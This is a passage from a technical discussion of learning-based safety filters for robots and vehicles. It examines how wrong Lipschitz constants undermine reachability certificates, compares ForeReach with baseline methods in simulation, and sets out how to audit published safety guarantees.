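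The experiments used two simulated systems, so each tube could be compared with the real path. The first is a point mass moving in a plane. At speeds above about 0.9, a force missing from the model slows it and pushes it sideways. The second is a vehicle with six states whose tyres reach their limit at a lateral acceleration of 8.8 m/s². The model is exact below that limit, but beyond it the vehicle turns less than the model predicts.

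For each system, some plans follow a corridor with recorded transitions, and others, called unsupported, enter a region with no recorded transitions nearby. The vehicle's corridor consists of hard turns in one direction, and its unsupported plans turn hard in the other. The table shows how often the tubes contained the real path on unsupported plans, and what share of the safe corridor plans each method certified.

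| Method | Real path inside tube, 25 transitions | Same, 400 transitions | Safe corridor plans certified, 25 transitions | Same, 400 transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForeReach | 100% | 100% | 49% | 98% |
| One error bound for all data | 42% | 4% | 7% | 98% |
| One error bound per region | 42% | 90% | 7% | 7% |
| Gaussian fit to the errors | 15% | 17% | 98% | 100% |
| Gaussian process, 2 standard deviations | 7% | 1% | 96% | 100% |
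| Gaussian process, 3 standard deviations | 22% | 10% | 93% | 100% |
| Earlier Lipschitz method (Alanwar and colleagues, 2023) | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A single error bound for all data became less reliable as the data grew. The additional transitions came from the corridor and narrowed the tube there, but the method applied the same bound to turns in the other direction. On the point mass, the method certified every unsupported plan, although none of its tubes contained the real path. Half of those plans were unsafe, and the rest were safe by luck.

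ForeReach's 100% counts only the plans for which it completed a tube. With 400 transitions, it declined 94.7% of the unsupported plans because the sets left the guarantee domain. It completed tubes for the remaining 5.3% but declined those plans too, because the tubes came too close to an obstacle. It was safe here mainly because it did not certify plans far from the data.

ForeReach still certified most safe plans when the declared constant was too large. Huang and colleagues derived valid constants for the vehicle from parameter ranges of ±5%, ±10% and ±20%, which gave matrices with norms 1.2, 1.6 and 2.8 times that of their certified matrix. With these constants, ForeReach certified 99%, 98% and 87% of the safe corridor plans and issued no false certificates for unsupported plans.

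### The wrong declaration

For the opposite test, Huang and colleagues chose a model error that is the same at every recorded transition and rises beyond a speed threshold. Its empirical Lipschitz constant in the tested region was 31.7 times the declared one. The declared constant still passed the consistency check in step 1, because equal recorded errors are consistent with any constant, even zero. Three slope estimators, including Strongin's and the one used in LACKI, returned 0.000 on these data, so estimating the constant would have been no safer than declaring it.

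Without measurement noise, the tube was too narrow and missed the real path. The simulated machine reached the obstacle while following a certified plan.

With bounded noise, the same constant again passed the check, but ForeReach declined the plan at step 7 of the motion because the noise bound had widened the envelopes and brought the tube too close to the obstacle. The decision was correct, but it had nothing to do with the error in the constant, which was still too small. With a perfect sensor, ForeReach would again have issued a false certificate.

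Huang and colleagues also halved the declared constant. The consistency check rejected the halved constant in only 9 of 140 conditions, each a combination of system, sample size, noise setting and random seed. The check works better when the error is equally steep everywhere. The band of wrong constants that passed was 0.092 wide for a linear model error and 0.850 wide for an error with a speed threshold.

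These examples are constructed, so they do not show how often real machines have such thresholds. But tyre limits are common, and engineers have good reasons to collect most of their data at moderate speeds.

### What the available checks can show

Every check compares an observed difference with the largest difference the declared constant allows. If the observed difference is larger even once, the constant or the noise bound is too small. But the constant is valid only if it holds for every pair of points in the guarantee domain, and a finite number of observations can always miss the bump described earlier. The checks below can therefore refute a constant but not confirm it. They differ in how likely they are to find an error and how much effort the search takes.

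Engineers can check whether a declared constant is too small by comparing all pairs of recorded transitions, which requires no new experiments. If two transitions lie 0.05 apart and their errors differ by 0.06, the slope is 1.2, which refutes L = 0.8. But if each reading can be off by 0.01, the declared constant allows a difference of 0.8 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.06, and the same pair no longer refutes it. A constant obtained by multiplying the largest slope in the same data by a safety factor of at least 1 always passes this check, so passing is not evidence that the constant is large enough.

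Engineers can also test the constant on new transitions from normal operation. If 300 independent transitions all satisfy the error bound, the engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such transitions violate it. At ten steps per second, though, a 1% rate means a violation every ten seconds on average. To show with the same confidence that violations average less than one per hour, they would need about 108,000 independent transitions without a violation, and successive steps of one drive are not independent. The result is useful for describing the error on the robot's usual routes, but it does not bound L*, and it no longer applies when a new controller takes the robot elsewhere.

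Searching for steep regions can be far more efficient if the engineers know where to look. Following the slope uphill from gentle driving fails for the six-state vehicle, because the error there is exactly zero and so has no slope. An engineer who knows about tyres would start with hard cornering. At a steering angle of 0.2 radians, the simulated vehicle reaches its limit at about 10.4 m/s. Even when acceleration exceeds the limit by 1 m/s², the factor that switches the error on is only about 0.00005, so the tests have to go well past the limit.

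Such tests can be dangerous on a real machine. Running them in a simulator avoids the danger but can reveal only the steep regions that the simulator's programmers included.

The robot can also check the constant by comparing each predicted state with the state it reaches. The error threshold should depend on the distance to the recorded data. Suppose the nearest recorded transition is 0.01 away and had an error of 0.01. If L = 0.8 is valid, the new error can be at most 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.018, so an observed error of 0.03 shows that L is too small. An alarm set at the uniform bound of 0.05 would not detect this.

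Sensor noise makes such an alarm less sensitive. If the measured error can be off by 0.02, an alarm set at 0.05 would sometimes go off although the real error is within its bound. Raising the threshold to 0.07 prevents this, but a real error of 0.09 may then go unnoticed. Fiedler and colleagues discuss a related problem in LoSBO, where a safe setting can produce a reading below the safety threshold and trigger a costly emergency stop. They suggest doubling the noise allowance in the filter, which keeps the machine far enough from the threshold that readings from safe settings no longer fall below it.

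Even a perfect alarm may come too late, because the robot can measure the error only after making the step. In the opening example, the first error it observes may be 0.13, and by then it can no longer stop. Smaller errors may not come first, because at 2 m/s the robot travels 20 centimetres between comparisons, which may take it from dry floor to the middle of a puddle. The emergency braking then relies on the same model and the same false bound.

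Adding a reserve to the margin would give the alarm time to respond, but the reserve would have to be at least as large as the first violation. Without a valid Lipschitz constant, engineers need another bound on the error, such as one based on a limit on the forces missing from the model.

Engineers can raise the constant after a violation, but the new value may still be too small. Suppose the robot survives an error of 0.11 at a distance of 0.05 from a transition with an error of 0.01. The slope is then at least (0.11 − 0.01)/0.05 = 2.0. Raising the constant to 2.0 raises ε to 0.11, which is still below the possible 0.13. A larger constant may be sufficient, but the engineers would again be guessing. They also have to recompute every certificate that used the old constant, and the robot may be in a state where no control passes the stricter filter.

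*Transfer Learning in Bandits with Latent Continuity* (Park, Shin and colleagues, 2021) shows that continual updating can even make the problem worse. In its simulation, an algorithm repeatedly chooses among six options. The best option has an average reward of 0.2005, while its neighbours, 0.001 away, have an average reward of 0.0005, so the true constant L* is 200. With a declared constant of 0.1, the neighbours' results imply that the best option's average reward is at most 0.0006, which gives the algorithm no reason to try it.

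A second version recalculated the constant from its observations after every choice. Over 50,000 choices, it did even worse than the version with the fixed value of 0.1, because its low estimate kept it from sampling the option that would have corrected the estimate. An algorithm that assumed no Lipschitz constant did about as well as one that knew the correct value. A safety filter with too small a constant has the opposite problem. It lets the robot enter the steep region, and the observations that correct the constant come from the resulting safety violation.

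### Auditing a published guarantee

An audit should first check which function the constant bounds, because even a tight bound on the wrong function doesn't support the proof. The reader can find the line where the constant first appears and note which two values it compares. *Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the Jacobian norm of the true traffic dynamics to bound the size of the next state. Those dynamics are unknown, so the proof substitutes the learned model's Jacobian "as a proxy", a step that even a certified bound on the learned model's Jacobian would not fix.

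A second problem is that the inequality bounds the next state by a multiple of the current one, so a state of zero could only be followed by zero. If the state counts waiting cars, for example, an empty junction would have to stay empty.

A bound can also be too small because its constants leave out an input. The aircraft-wing filter in *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* has constants for changes in state and control. Its proof compares the new transition with a stored one under the same gust. In flight, the gust differs from the one in the stored simulation, and no term in the bound accounts for the difference.

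The constant has to hold for every pair of points to which the proof applies it, and the filter has to detect when the machine leaves that domain. The wing paper proves its theorem with global constants, but its filter uses local ones computed from tiny changes around the current state. The stored states it compares with may lie well outside that neighbourhood. ForeReach, by contrast, checks the domain at every step. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the set had left the domain in 39,807 of 186,000 checks.

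The proof must use norms and units consistently. The wing filter measures the effect of a control change in a weighted norm that divides each state component by its typical size c_i, then uses the result to bound a single component in its original units. The printed formula omits the factor of c_i needed to convert back. The control term could therefore be five times too small for a component with a typical size of 5, while for a typical size of 0.01 it would be a hundred times larger than necessary, which is safe.

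*Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) assumes a known Lipschitz constant for its reward and constraint functions, but notes that the constant can also be approximated from data. An engineer who approximates it no longer satisfies the assumption, so the safety theorem then depends on the estimate not being too small.

For their vehicle, Huang and colleagues multiplied their original constants by 1.5 and checked the results against bounds derived from the equations. The enlarged constants passed, but the original ones were only 0.1% and 0.3% below the certified bounds, so the check would not have confirmed them.

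If the source for the constant is weak, the reader can calculate how large the constant can be before the certificate fails. In the opening example, this limit is (0.06 − 0.01)/0.05 = 1.0, only 1.25 times the declared value. The limit for the room-temperature certificate discussed earlier was about 54 times the declared value. A rough physical argument may be enough to defend the room-temperature certificate, but it is hardly enough for the one in the opening example.

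The last item, the stated probability, may refer to repeated data collection, as in the planner of Knuth and colleagues, or to functions that resemble a set of random ones, as with Tokmak and colleagues. In both cases, it differs from the share of safe runs on one machine. An average gives an even weaker guarantee. The traffic paper defines its model error as an expected relative error, and an average of 1% is compatible with an error of 100% in one case out of a hundred.

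A deterministic guarantee is not necessarily stronger than a probabilistic one. LoSBO's guarantee is deterministic, so noise within its stated bound can never make it fail. But the guarantee doesn't include the probability that the Lipschitz constant is too small, so the engineer has to account for that separately. An engineer who is 95% sure of the constant and 99% sure of the noise bound can conclude only that all the tested settings are safe with a probability of at least 94%.
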